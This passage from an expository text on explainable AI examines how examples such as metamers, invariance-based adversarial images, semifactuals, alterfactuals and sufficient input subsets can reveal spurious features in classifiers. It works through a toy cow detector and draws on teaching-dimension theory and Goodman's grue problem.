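The result looks like image 2 but gets exactly the same 1,000 scores as image 1. The network had an error rate of 29.5 percent on ImageNet, about the same as common image classifiers of the time. A gradual search produced similar images for ResNet-152, an ordinary network that isn't invertible, but the scores matched only approximately.

Jacobsen and colleagues call such an image an invariance-based adversarial example, because a person's label changes while the model's output stays the same. In an ordinary adversarial example, only the model's label changes. The same mislabelled picture can be either kind, depending on what we compare it with. For example, the cow detector rejects a picture of a cow with very little grass, at (1, 0.1), with a score of −0.2. Only the model's label changes if we start from the cow in the pasture, but only a person's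 label changes if we start from a picture at (0, 0.1), which has the same grass but no cow. Looking for equivalent inputs is therefore another way to find inputs in the same disagreement region.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training objective for models treating different inputs as the same. It rewards scores for predicting the label, but not for using all the evidence relevant to it. Once a few features are enough to predict the label, the rest of the evidence can remain in the numbers that the classifier ignores.

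They tested this with handwritten digits, adding to each training image one pixel whose position revealed the digit. An invertible network trained in the usual way made no errors on those images, but misclassified 57 percent of test digits without the extra pixel. Adding a penalty for leaving information about the class in the unused numbers reduced the error to 35 percent. When the background texture revealed the digit instead, the penalty reduced the error from 74 to 60 percent. The networks ignored the shape of the digit because they relied on a spurious feature, so excessive invariance and a spurious correlation were the same fault in this case. The penalty is only a partial remedy, and their version requires an invertible network.

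### When a robust model ignores real changes

Invariance-based adversarial examples are trivial to find if the change can be any size and only the model's label must stay the same. Any 3 that a digit classifier mistakes for an 8 is then "equivalent" to every 8 it classifies correctly. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) therefore considered only changes within a fixed distance. They also required that people could still read the result as a digit.

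Tramèr and colleagues criticise the standard defence against faint noise, which trains a model to keep its label for every change up to some size ε. Simple measures of distance don't match human judgment. A few added strokes may turn a 3 into a 5, while a larger change in brightness leaves it a 3. If ε is small, meaningless changes just beyond the limit can still flip the model's label, but a large ε forces the model to ignore some changes that produce a different digit. They prove that constructing a distance measure without this problem is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

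They demonstrated the second failure on a digit classifier. For 87 percent of the test digits, its answer was correct and mathematically guaranteed to stay the same if each pixel changed by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. A program altered 100 digits within this limit to make them resemble the most similar digits of another class. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits.

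People agreed on a new digit for 37 percent of the automated changes and 88 percent of the hand-made ones. The guaranteed model's labels matched people's on 60 percent of the automated cases (63 percent in the paper's detailed results) and only 12 percent of the hand-made ones. Even the 60 percent figure makes the model look better than it was, because many of the automated changes did not change the digit people saw, and the model gave the original label to 96 percent of the automated cases. The guarantee was mathematically correct, but it covered changes that should have altered the model's answer.

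Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern in other models. On successful changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, an ordinary network agreed with people 33 percent of the time, while a network trained to withstand changes of that size never did. The experiments used only handwritten digits because no other image task had models that could resist such large changes, so the size of the effect for photographs is unknown.

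These results seem to conflict with the finding that adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable. Tramèr and colleagues reply that they studied a model's final label under limited changes to the input, whereas related work on robust networks had studied internal activations with no limit on the change. Adversarial training can thus make a network more like people when equivalent inputs are those with matching activations, but less like them when equivalent inputs are those that keep the same label under limited changes.

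### Turning a goose into a dog

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, developed a method for exploring level sets that works on ordinary image networks. Level Set Traversal starts from a source image, such as a goose, and moves towards a target image, such as a Scottish terrier, while the model's confidence in "goose" stays high. It repeats four steps:

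1. Compute the difference Δ between the target and the current image.
2. Compute the gradient g of the model's confidence, and remove the part of Δ that lies along it: Δ⊥ = Δ − (Δ·g / ‖g‖²) g.
3. Move the image some way along Δ⊥, and add a small correction that raises the confidence again.
4. Stop if the confidence has fallen too far below that of the source image.

For the cow detector, we can do this in a single step. The source is the cow on a little grass, at (1, 0.2), and the target is a picture with no cow and little grass, at (0, 0.1). Then Δ = (−1, −0.1) and g = (2, 3), so Δ⊥ = (−0.65, 0.43). The new picture is at (0.35, 0.63). It still scores 0.1, but a person would no longer label it "cow". It is far from the target because the detector has only one direction in which the score stays the same.

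With an image network, the search has many more such directions to choose from. A picture with 150,000 pixel values and one score has 149,999 of them. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, and the difference between the goose and the terrier were unrelated to the weights, the part of that difference to remove would typically be about 1/√150,000 of the total, or 0.3 percent, so nearly all of the terrier would remain. Real networks are not linear, so the algorithm has to take many steps and correct itself.

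Balasubramanian and colleagues ran the method on about 1,000 source images with five targets each. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the final images typically differed from their targets by 0.008 per pixel value, about two steps of brightness. In their example, the network gave every image on the path the label "goose" with very high confidence, although the last one clearly shows a dog. Images on the straight line between a source and its final image also kept the source label, with an average confidence of 0.96.

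The final image is practically a photograph of a terrier with a faint pattern added, much like an ordinary adversarial example. Balasubramanian and colleagues point out that, unlike with this image, if we blend an ordinary adversarial image with a real image of the class that the model assigns to it, the model's confidence in that class drops to almost zero partway through the blend. This difference is interesting for understanding the shape of level sets, but it doesn't matter to a viewer, who sees a dog labelled "goose" in both cases.

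### What a single equivalent input can tell a viewer

Balasubramanian and colleagues write that the existence of level sets "is not very significant in itself", and that what matters is how far they extend. Their extent is a serious problem for explanation by example. The terrier appeared because the researchers chose it as the target, and the network also classified near-copies of a meerkat, an academic gown and a cleaver as geese. A viewer who saw only the terrier might think the network confuses geese with dogs, although it may never do so with an unaltered photograph.

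The other methods have the same weakness. Feather and colleagues started their metamers from noise, and many of the late-layer ones still looked like noise at the end. Jacobsen and colleagues' images looked like whichever second image supplied the unused numbers. When a level set contains something close to almost any picture, the starting point and the search method largely determine which member a viewer sees.

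Changing the search can also make the same network seem closer to or further from human perception. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) adds a term to the search that can make any model appear to share very little with human perception. Feather and colleagues got the opposite effect with a term that favours smooth images, which made the metamers of an ordinary AlexNet easier to recognise. As with activation maximisation, an image may look natural or strange because of the regulariser rather than the network.

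The cow on a little grass and the empty pasture are more informative because they differ only in features that people can name, so no faint pattern could explain their equal scores. With a real network, a developer could look for pairs of unaltered photographs with the same score, but two photographs usually differ in hundreds of ways, and the effects of those differences could cancel out. Alterfactuals try to avoid this problem by changing only features that the model ignores.

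### Using metamers to compare models

Even if one metamer explains little, metamers can arguably still be used to compare models. If every network's metamers are made from the same starting noise with the same search, differences in how well people recognise them should come mainly from the networks. The size of level sets alone would not explain why adversarial training improved recognition and training with random noise did not. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* therefore recommends comparing models without any regulariser, as Feather and colleagues did in their main experiments.

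This reply is convincing for large differences between networks. Small differences could arise because the search lands on unusual metamers more often in some networks than in others. Feather and colleagues know of no reason to expect this, but say it is hard to rule out. The test can also only provide evidence against a model, because a network that passed its input on unchanged would have perfectly recognisable metamers without being able to recognise anything.

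Other measures of invariance can rank the same models differently. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that the final images for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 stayed further from their targets than those for an ordinary one, sometimes with visible traces of the source, which suggests that the adversarially trained network ignores less. But when they blended a source image with two of its final images, that network had an average confidence of 0.83 in the source class, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary network, so by that measure it ignores more.

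For a developer worried about cows on beaches, the most important question is whether networks with more recognisable metamers perform better on unusual images. Feather and colleagues checked 26 image networks against two common benchmarks of such images, which include distorted photographs, line drawings and silhouettes. The networks with more recognisable metamers did no better on either benchmark (ρ = −0.16 and −0.17, neither significant).

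## Showing what does not matter to the model

Semifactuals and alterfactuals are edited versions of an input that keep its label, so a viewer can see which changes made no difference. A related approach deletes as much of an input as possible without changing the label and shows what remains.

### "Even if" and "no matter what"

Suppose a lender looks only at income and approves every applicant who earns at least $75,000. An applicant who earns $100,000 gets the loan and asks why. The table adapts an example from *NoMatterXAI* (Nguyen, Michels and colleagues, 2024).

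| Explanation | What the applicant learns | Decision | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | If you earned $74,000, you would not get the loan | Changes | Crosses it |
| Semifactual | Even if you earned $76,000, you would get the loan | Stays | Falls from $25,000 to $1,000 |
| Alterfactual | No matter what your race is, you would get the loan on your current income | Stays | Stays at $25,000 |

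*On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning* (Kenny and Keane, 2020) presents PIECE, a program that produces semifactuals for image networks. PIECE finds internal features whose values would be unusual for another class, replaces them one at a time with values typical of that class, and stops just before the label changes. A generator then turns the modified features into an image. In one example, the loop of a handwritten 9 opens so far that the digit looks more like a 4, but the network still labels it "9".

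Researchers disagree about how large the change should be. Kenny and Keane rate a semifactual more highly the further it is from the original, while *Alterfactual Explanations* (Mertes, Karle and colleagues, 2022) describes semifactuals as small changes that end next to the boundary. For the cow in the pasture, at (1, 0.9), such a change stops just short of the nearest counterfactual, at about (0.67, 0.40), and is as easy to misread as that counterfactual.

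Most programs look for the largest change to a single feature, according to *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (Aryal and Keane, 2026). This works much better for the cow detector, s = 2a + 3g − 2.5. The grass can shrink only to about 0.17 before the label changes, but the animal can be removed entirely. The picture at (0, 0.9) still scores 0.2, so the detector outputs "cow" for an empty pasture. For the better detector, 4.9a + 0.1g − 2.5, the largest change removes all the grass and leaves the cow. A viewer could easily tell from these two pictures which detector has the fault.

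However, a semifactual about a different feature can hide the fault. The detector still outputs "cow" at (1, 0.2), with more than three-quarters of the grass gone, so a viewer might conclude that grass hardly matters. Kenny and Keane list semifactuals' ability to make a prediction seem incontestable as an advantage, but it is one only if the prediction is right.

Aryal and Keane try to make semifactuals more informative by naming the feature that keeps the decision the same. For example, an applicant could borrow much more and still be approved because their credit score is good enough. Their program moves from the original input to the semifactual in small steps and measures how much each feature contributes to the prediction. It looks for the feature whose contribution rises most as the contribution of the changed feature falls.

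For the cow detector, adding "because of the grass" would reveal the fault, but this rule would not find the grass. The rule works only when features interact, and the detector adds its two features together, so the grass contributes 2.7 at every step.

In a user study with 15 participants, people judged the longer explanation more useful in 69 percent of cases where the applicant got the loan and 80 percent where the applicant did not. This shows that people like the extra information, but the study did not test whether they understood the model better.

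### Changing as much as possible

Mertes and colleagues define an alterfactual of an input x as the input a that maximises the distance d(x, a) while satisfying

M(a) = M(x) and d(a, B) = d(x, B),

where M is the model's label and B is the decision boundary. The fixed distance to the boundary is supposed to ensure that only irrelevant features change. The change is as large as possible because a small one would not show that a feature can take any value.

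The cow detector shows that the first of these ideas can fail. Its boundary is a straight line, so pictures on the same side and at the same distance from it have the same score. For the cow on a little grass, at (1, 0.2), the alterfactual is therefore the empty pasture at (0, 0.87). Both features changed and both affect the score, but their effects cancelled out. A viewer who had learned that alterfactuals change only irrelevant features would wrongly conclude that the detector uses neither the animal nor the grass.

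Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant Irrelevance*, acknowledge that an unchanged distance does not guarantee that only irrelevant features changed, but say it was a good indicator in their experiments. They trained a generator to produce alterfactuals of images by minimising the sum of four losses:

1. The adversarial loss makes the images realistic by means of a competing network, as in StyleGAN2. Here the competing network also receives the label that each image should have.
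2. The classification loss penalises images that the classifier labels differently from the original.
3. The similarity loss penalises images that look like the original, according to a standard measure of structural similarity.
4. The distance loss is the absolute change in distance to the boundary. The boundary of a neural network is hard to calculate, so the program uses the boundary of a simpler linear classifier, which it fits to the network's last internal features.

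The generator was tested on a classifier that distinguishes ankle boots from sneakers. The classifier gave 96.2 percent of the alterfactuals the same label as the original, although their average similarity to the originals was only 0.32 (identical images score 1). The changes included the colour of the shoes and the width of the boot shaft.

The method worked less well in a further test without the distance loss, on greyscale photographs of people wearing face masks, where only 48.9 percent of the images kept their label. A developer should discard images whose label changed, as with invalid counterfactuals.

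### Do alterfactuals help people understand a model?

In the 2024 study, 131 participants tried to predict the shoe classifier's answers. One group saw only the original images, while the other three also saw counterfactuals, alterfactuals or both. Each participant judged eight images, four of which the classifier had mislabelled. The alterfactual group predicted the answers better than the counterfactual group (d = 0.51, about half a standard deviation) and the group without explanations (d = 0.79). Participants who saw both kinds of explanation did not do significantly better than those who saw only alterfactuals.

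Participants then rated whether the classifier used each of four features, such as the presence of a boot shaft and the colour of the shoe. The groups did not differ significantly on this task. Mertes and colleagues suggest that people already knew what distinguishes a boot from a sneaker, since even the group without explanations did well. The researchers also could not be certain which answers were right, because they had used other explanation methods to work out which features mattered.

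The better predictions may not reflect a better understanding of the classifier. The generator learns to make each alterfactual resemble the class that the classifier chose. If the classifier mistakes a boot for a sneaker, the alterfactual should look like a sneaker, and a participant could predict the classifier's answer by naming what the picture shows. Counterfactuals also reveal the answer, but they resemble the class that the classifier did not choose, so participants have to pick the other one.

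The 2022 study found the opposite pattern. Its 113 participants saw decisions by an imaginary program that detects forged historical documents. The program classified a document as a forgery if it had at most 50 words, or if it had 51 to 150 words and the parchment was light or medium in colour. It never used the year. People who saw alterfactuals were better at judging which features mattered than people who saw counterfactuals (d = 0.89), but the groups did not differ significantly in predicting the program's decisions. Most of the benefit came from better judgments about parchment colour, which mattered only for documents of 51 to 150 words. People who saw both kinds of explanation understood the features less well than those who saw only alterfactuals, possibly because they had too much information.

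This study's advantage is that the researchers knew the program's rules. But they moved participants who never opened an explanation into the group without explanations, so the groups were no longer randomly assigned. The reported statistics suggest that only 45 people remained in the three groups with explanations.

The difference between the studies makes some sense, because people can learn more from alterfactuals about forged documents than about shoes, which everybody knows. But neither study had participants look for a fault, so we don't know whether alterfactuals would help them notice a spurious feature.

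Nguyen and colleagues came closer to this question with a study of text classifiers. Their program creates alterfactuals by replacing unimportant words with opposites, provided that the label stays the same and the classifier's confidence barely changes. In one example, a classifier for toxic comments gave the same label whether the comment called something "incoherent" or "coherent". The researchers asked people which of two classifiers was less gender-biased, and the 120 participants whose answers they kept did better than chance. However, the explanations included how often each classifier's decisions stayed the same when the genders in a text changed, so participants could answer by comparing two percentages without looking at any examples.

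### Deleting everything that the model does not need

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, look for the parts of an input that are enough for the model's decision by themselves. A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of features S for which

f(x_S) ≥ τ.

Here f is the model's confidence, τ is a chosen threshold, and x_S is the input with every feature outside S masked. The program finds such a subset by repeatedly masking the feature whose loss lowers the confidence least, until every feature is masked. It then restores features in reverse order until the confidence reaches τ. It can also mask this subset and search the rest of the input for another.

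Carter and colleagues mask a feature by giving it its average value in the data. For the cow detector, with equal numbers of the two kinds of training picture, the average is half an animal and half a field of grass. The results differ from those of simply deleting a feature:

| What remains of the cow in the pasture | a | g | Score of the grass-reliant detector | Score of the better detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
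| Grass, with the animal deleted | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −2.41 |
| Animal, with the grass deleted | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 2.4 |
| Grass, with an average animal | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.04 |
| Animal, with average grass | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.45 |

After deletion, the first detector outputs "cow" for the grass alone but not for the animal alone. If the removed feature is instead replaced with its average value and the threshold is 0.5, the detector outputs "cow" for either feature alone. The viewer would still learn that grass can lead the detector to output "cow", but not that the detector fails to recognize a cow without grass.

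*Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) uses a definition that draws the missing values from a distribution that depends on the remaining features. This makes the input more realistic, but in the cow detector's training data, every picture with 0.9 grass contains a cow, so both detectors would keep the label "cow" when only the grass is fixed, even though the better one almost ignores grass. A generator whose training pictures show cows only in pastures causes the same problem. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) averages the prediction over a reference distribution, so its result also depends on the developer's choice of distribution.

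Sufficient subsets can be informative when people can read them. Carter and colleagues compared two networks that predict how highly a beer review rates the aroma. For one of them, the subsets included "delicious" and "very nice". These words are general praise, so the network may partly be treating praise for the beer as praise for its aroma.

The results for photographs were stranger. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) found that networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, needed on average less than 5 percent of an image's pixels to remain at least 99 percent confident. One ImageNet network needed about 9 percent of the image to remain 90 percent confident. Some of the remaining pixels came from recognisable things, such as bamboo in a picture of a panda or the plate and table around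 a pizza, but most looked meaningless. When four people saw only 5 percent of the pixels in each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they classified 19.2 percent of the images correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, used a similar method on text, called input reduction, which repeatedly removes the least important word for as long as the model's answer stays the same. One model read a passage and correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" It gave the same answer when the question was reduced to the word "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

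This result was typical. On average, 2.3 words remained in questions about a passage and in questions about an image. In a third task, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, only 1.5 words of the second sentence remained. When people were given the reduced questions instead of the full ones, their score fell from 81 to 32 percent for passages and from 76 to 41 percent for images.

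### A wrong concept or an abnormal input?

Strictly speaking, these remnants are part of the model's concept. But a person would usually say that the question "did" has no answer, and the models in these experiments had to output one. A developer needs to know whether the model also relies on the same words or pixels in normal inputs.

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since models learn from complete sentences and are never trained to be unsure about fragments. To test a remedy, they trained the models further, rewarding uncertainty on reduced inputs. The average question about a passage then kept 5.0 words instead of 2.3, and the question about Tesla became "spend Astor money on?" Accuracy on complete questions hardly changed. The model evidently did not need its confidence in "did" to answer complete questions, which supports their explanation.

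But overconfidence may not be the only cause. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced sentences from the third task to a model with a different design, it chose the same answer, out of three possible, 81.3 percent of the time. The two models are unlikely to agree that often by chance. Earlier research had found that the second sentence of each example in this dataset often contains spurious clues to the answer, and both models may have learned them.

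Carter and colleagues argue that the image remnants contain real patterns in the data. They trained new networks using 5 percent of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 image. One design reached 92.5 percent accuracy on test images reduced in the same way, which matched its accuracy with full images. With randomly chosen pixels, it reached 50 percent.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because even in the test images the original network's responses determined which pixels to keep, with the aim of preserving its answer. The pixels' positions alone could therefore reveal that answer to the new network. Sadiku and colleagues tested their altered bird photographs more strictly, by having their new network classify unaltered ones.

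Other networks trained on full images also rarely classified the remnants correctly. One network classified its own remnants with 94.8 percent accuracy, but a second network of the same design was right on only 25.8 percent of them. Carter and colleagues take this to mean that many different patterns in the data are each enough to identify a class. It could also mean that the search exploits quirks of one network, as it often does with metamers. However, the sufficient subsets were smaller for images that the networks misclassified, even though the networks were less confident about those images. This suggests that the remnants have some connection to mistakes on complete images.

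Deleting parts of an input can also leave a subset that is enough to preserve the prediction but played no part in the original decision. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of a review that contains the word "amazing" twice. Either copy alone preserves the prediction, but the model did not use the second to reach it. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) makes the same point.

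The first few deletions can therefore be more useful to look at than the final remnant. In another example from Feng and colleagues, a passage describes where two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, practised before the Super Bowl. The question asks about the Broncos, but input reduction removed the word "Broncos" first. A person could no longer tell which team the question was about, but the model gave the same answer with about the same confidence. This result is harder to dismiss as a reaction to an abnormal input because the question was still nearly complete.

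To test whether an image model relies on a suspicious feature, a developer can find a normal photograph that contains only that feature, such as an empty pasture. If a network seems to recognise pandas by bamboo, we could show it bamboo without a panda. Backgrounds alone are probably sufficient much less often than the pixel experiments suggest, since the models that Bersch and colleagues tested could seldom name an object removed from the picture.

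## What must be true for an example to reveal a wrong concept

Several things have to go right before a viewer can learn from examples that a cow detector relies on grass. The argument from examples to understanding has five premises:

1. At least one example lies in the disagreement region, or a pair of examples crosses the model's boundary without crossing the intended one.
2. The change that the viewer can see is the change that moved the model.
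3. The viewer notices this change and can name it.
4. The viewer generalises correctly from the examples to the model's rule.
5. The viewer knows which label the intended concept gives each example.

Proving that the model makes a mistake only requires showing one input it mislabels to someone who knows the right label. The other premises matter because a developer also wants to know why the model made the mistake and where it will make more.

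### Finding a mistake and seeing its cause

The two options in the first premise are equivalent. If the model gives two pictures different labels and a person would give them the same label, the model must have mislabelled one of them. Counterfactuals are the best way to find such pairs, because they cross the model's decision boundary by definition. Prototypes usually fail to reveal them, and counterfactuals also fail if the generator can produce only pictures like those in training.

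Bell and Wang observe that researchers typically investigate a spurious correlation only when their test set exposes it. A search for examples has the advantage that it can go beyond the test set. Viewers who see scores as well as labels can sometimes detect a fault without seeing a mistake. The cow detector, s = 2a + 3g − 2.5, gives a whole cow a score of 2.2 on 90 percent grass and 0.1 on 20 percent grass. Both pictures get the correct label, but the drop in score shows that grass matters.

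Editing one feature of a real input supports the second premise best, because a faint pattern or a second visible change is then unlikely to have caused the new label.

Viewers are most likely to notice large changes to features that have names, such as an applicant's income. Slight changes in the amount of grass are easy to miss, and compression traces are invisible. Even an obvious change can be hard to name. Someone who sees the grass disappear might say that the detector relies on grass, on the colour green or on outdoor scenes. All three descriptions fit the pair of pictures but lead to different predictions about a cow on a green carpet.

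### Many rules fit the same examples

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that this problem arises for any finite set of cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains his example, in which every emerald examined before some future time t is green. Goodman defined the word "grue" to apply to things examined before t if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. These observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second rule implies that any emerald first examined after t will be blue. We could invent infinitely many words like this.

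Goodman argued that whether the definition of "grue" mentions a time depends on the language we start with, so the mention of a time is not a reason to dismiss the word as artificial. Let "bleen" apply to things examined before t if they are blue and to all other things if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to mention t to define "green".

Anyone who studies the cow detector faces the same difficulty. They might have twenty pairs of pictures in which the detector stops labeling a cow when the grass is removed. These pairs fit the rule "cows need grass", but if none of the pictures contains snow, they also fit "cows need grass except in snow".

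Goodman's solution was that people prefer "entrenched" words, meaning those they have often used in past generalisations. "Green" is far more entrenched than "grue". This seems to describe well how a viewer would generalise from examples, but it gives little reason to think the viewer will be right. A network's training does not favour rules that are easy to state in English. Few viewers would have thought that the bird classifier relied on compression traces, whereas "this head looks like that head" came naturally.

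Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, measured how wrong an informal generalisation can be. They studied scores for how much individual words contribute to a text classifier's output, but readers can generalise from a few scores in the same way as from a few examples. In one sentence, the word "memorable" contributed 0.48 towards a positive label. A reader might conclude that words even more positive than "memorable" contribute at least as much, but this was true only 3.1 percent of the time. To be right about 90 percent of the time, the reader could predict only that such words contribute at least −0.01, which is nearly useless because it is also true of about 71 percent of all words.

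People may also infer too much from counterfactuals. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine a 32-year-old with $4,000 in the bank who learns that a balance of $14,000 would have secured a loan. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that having more than $14,000 would also work and that being two years older makes no difference. She may also assume that similar applicants would get similar advice. All of these assumptions can be false if the model's decision boundary is complicated, and she can't check them from the counterfactual alone. Günther and colleagues therefore want lenders to state the range of cases in which the advice holds.

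### How many examples are enough?

The number of examples that a viewer needs depends on which rules the viewer considers possible. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, measure this with the teaching dimension. For a set of possible rules C, it is

TD(C) = max over rules c in C of (the size of the smallest set of labelled examples that fits only c).

A helpful teacher chooses the examples, and the maximum means that the hardest rule in the set determines the result.

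Two examples can be enough to teach a threshold. In *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, Liu and Zhu (2015) consider rules that answer "yes" for every whole number from some threshold upwards, on a scale from 1 to 10. To teach a threshold of 9, the teacher shows that 8 gets "no" and 9 gets "yes", since every other threshold gets one of these wrong. Similarly, if a viewer knows that the cow detector has a grass threshold for whole cows, measured in whole percentages, it is enough to show that the detector rejects a whole cow on 16 percent grass and accepts one on 17 percent.

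If the threshold can be any real number, no finite set of examples fits only one rule, because there is always a gap between the closest "no" and the closest "yes". Two examples are enough again if the viewer has a fixed way to choose a threshold within the gap, such as taking the midpoint.

For rules that require several features at once, the best set of examples combines two kinds from earlier sections. Suppose there are five yes-or-no features, and the rule answers "yes" when feature 1 is absent and features 2 and 5 are present. Goldman and Kearns give this set:

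| Features present | Answer | What the viewer learns |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 | yes | Starting point |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | yes | Features 3 and 4 do not matter |
| 1, 2, 5 | no | Feature 1 must be absent |
| 5 | no | Feature 2 must be present |
| 2 | no | Feature 5 must be present |

The second example is an alterfactual of the starting point, and the last three are counterfactuals that change one feature each. In general, a rule with r relevant features takes r + 2 examples if at least one feature is irrelevant. These few examples suffice only if the viewer already knows that the rule has this simple form.

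Ruling out exceptions is much harder. Goldman and Kearns consider n inputs, one rule that answers "yes" to all of them, and n rival rules that each answer "no" to a different single input. One example, the exception, is enough to show that a particular rival is correct, but showing that the rule without exceptions is correct takes all n examples, because each "yes" eliminates only one rival.

A single input that the model labels differently from what was intended proves that the model has a fault. Proving that it has no faults would require checking every input, since any unchecked input could be mislabelled. There are far too many possible photographs for anyone to check them all, so examples cannot prove that a photograph classifier has no faults.

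Random testing can show that faults are rare, which is often good enough. If the detector labels a thousand randomly chosen pictures correctly, we can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 0.3 percent, though only for pictures from the same source.

### Can the nearest counterfactual do better?

A nearest counterfactual gives the viewer more information than an ordinary labelled example, because it also shows that every closer input has the same label as the original. *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (Mansouri, Simon and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner who chooses an input and receives its label and its nearest counterfactual. One query identifies a threshold exactly, because the counterfactual is the threshold. Two queries identify a box with sides parallel to the axes, in any number of dimensions. The learner asks about the lowest and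 highest corners of the space and receives the matching corners of the box.

The advantage depends on the counterfactual being the nearest one. If it only has to lie within a distance that the learner chooses, finding a threshold takes about as many queries as with labels alone. In practice, most counterfactual searches cannot guarantee that they have found the smallest change.

Some rules are also hard to learn from true nearest counterfactuals. Mansouri and colleagues start with rules that require some subset of m features to be present. A learner can identify such a rule with one query. They then add a single feature that always flips the label when it changes. The search can now return that same uninformative change every time, so the learner needs m queries. Faint noise has a similar effect on image counterfactuals, since it is a tiny change that flips almost any label.

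Rules with exceptions to their exceptions can take far more queries to learn. With 20 yes-or-no features, the learner may need at least 262,143. Mansouri and colleagues also assume that the learner knows the family of possible rules and exactly how the program selects counterfactuals. They accept that this is often unrealistic, and a person who sees a few counterfactuals usually doesn't know either of these things.

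Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, prove a more general limit. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could be. Counterfactuals are not informative if the score could be any differentiable function, unless the viewer also knows that the score cannot change faster than a certain rate.

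Such knowledge helps with the cow detector, whose score changes by at most √13 ≈ 3.6 per unit of distance. A viewer who knows this and sees a score of −0.5 for the picture of the whole cow without grass can infer that the detector outputs "not a cow" for every picture within 0.5 / 3.6 ≈ 0.14 of that one. Without a limit on the rate, the viewer could not be sure about even the closest pictures.

An example can prove that a model is at fault however complicated the model's boundary is. If the detector rejects a whole cow, it has made a mistake. Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations of single decisions give no tangible information about complex black-box models unless the developer adds such guarantees. They are right about inferring the rest of a rule from one decision, but proving a fault doesn't require that inference.

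### Choosing examples for a particular viewer

If viewers favour some rules over others, a program can take this into account when it selects examples. Bayesian teaching does so by simulating what a viewer would infer. *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes the general method, which we can write as

P_T(x | Θ) ∝ P_L(Θ | x) P(x).

Θ is the conclusion the teacher wants the viewer to reach, such as "the detector relies on grass". P_L(Θ | x) is the probability that a modelled viewer assigns to Θ after seeing example x, and P(x) is the teacher's prior probability of choosing x. The teacher therefore favours examples that would lead the modelled viewer to the right conclusion.

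Suppose a viewer initially gives a probability of 0.9 to "the detector looks only at the animal" and 0.1 to "the detector relies on grass". A correctly labelled cow in a pasture fits both ideas equally well, so the second probability stays at 0.1. Now suppose the detector rejects a cow on a beach, and the viewer thinks this would happen 5 percent of the time under the first idea and 90 percent of the time under the second. The probability of reliance on grass rises to

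(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.67.

If the teacher has only these two pictures to choose from and no prior preference, it will choose the beach 87 percent of the time. Mothilal and colleagues also modelled the viewer when they evaluated counterfactuals, using a nearest-neighbour classifier, but their viewer had no prior beliefs about the model.

Real viewers do seem to start by assuming that a model will agree with them. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, call this belief projection. They showed people photographs and asked which of two labels the image classifier ResNet-50 would choose. The classifier had labelled twice as many of the photographs incorrectly as correctly, including a barn that it labelled "flagpole". One group saw no explanations. Another saw four examples selected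 by Bayesian teaching, two from each category, together with heat maps.

| Viewer | Correct predictions when the classifier was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary viewer who knows the true label and always expects the classifier to choose it | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Participants without explanations | 85.3% | 32.5% | 49.8% |
| Participants with examples and heat maps | 78.9% | 44.0% | 55.0% |
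| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Participants without explanations behaved rather like the imaginary viewer. Those who saw explanations trusted the classifier less, which helped overall, but they still predicted its mistakes less accurately than a coin toss would have.

The examples also account for little of this improvement. Across all 631 participants in 15 conditions, heat maps helped people predict the classifier's mistakes, but adding examples had no significant effect. Examples selected as helpful worked better than random ones when the classifier was right, but not significantly better when it was wrong (p = 0.08).

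This is disappointing for Bayesian teaching as a way to expose faults, but the experiment was a poor test of that use. The examples were training photographs of the two categories, so they showed people what barns and flagpoles look like but none of the classifier's mistakes. The modelled viewer was a modified ResNet-50, which shares most of its design with the classifier. Its estimates of the examples' helpfulness predicted people's success when the classifier was right, but were unrelated to their success when it was wrong. A better test would select examples from the classifier's mistakes and use a modelled viewer that shares people's expectations.

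### When the right label is unclear

A viewer can recognise a mistake only if they know the right answer. Complete, ordinary objects in unusual settings are the best examples, because nobody doubts that a cow on a beach is a cow. Metamers that look like noise are among the worst, since they may have no right label. With photographs of the retina, it may take a specialist to tell whether a model's label is wrong.

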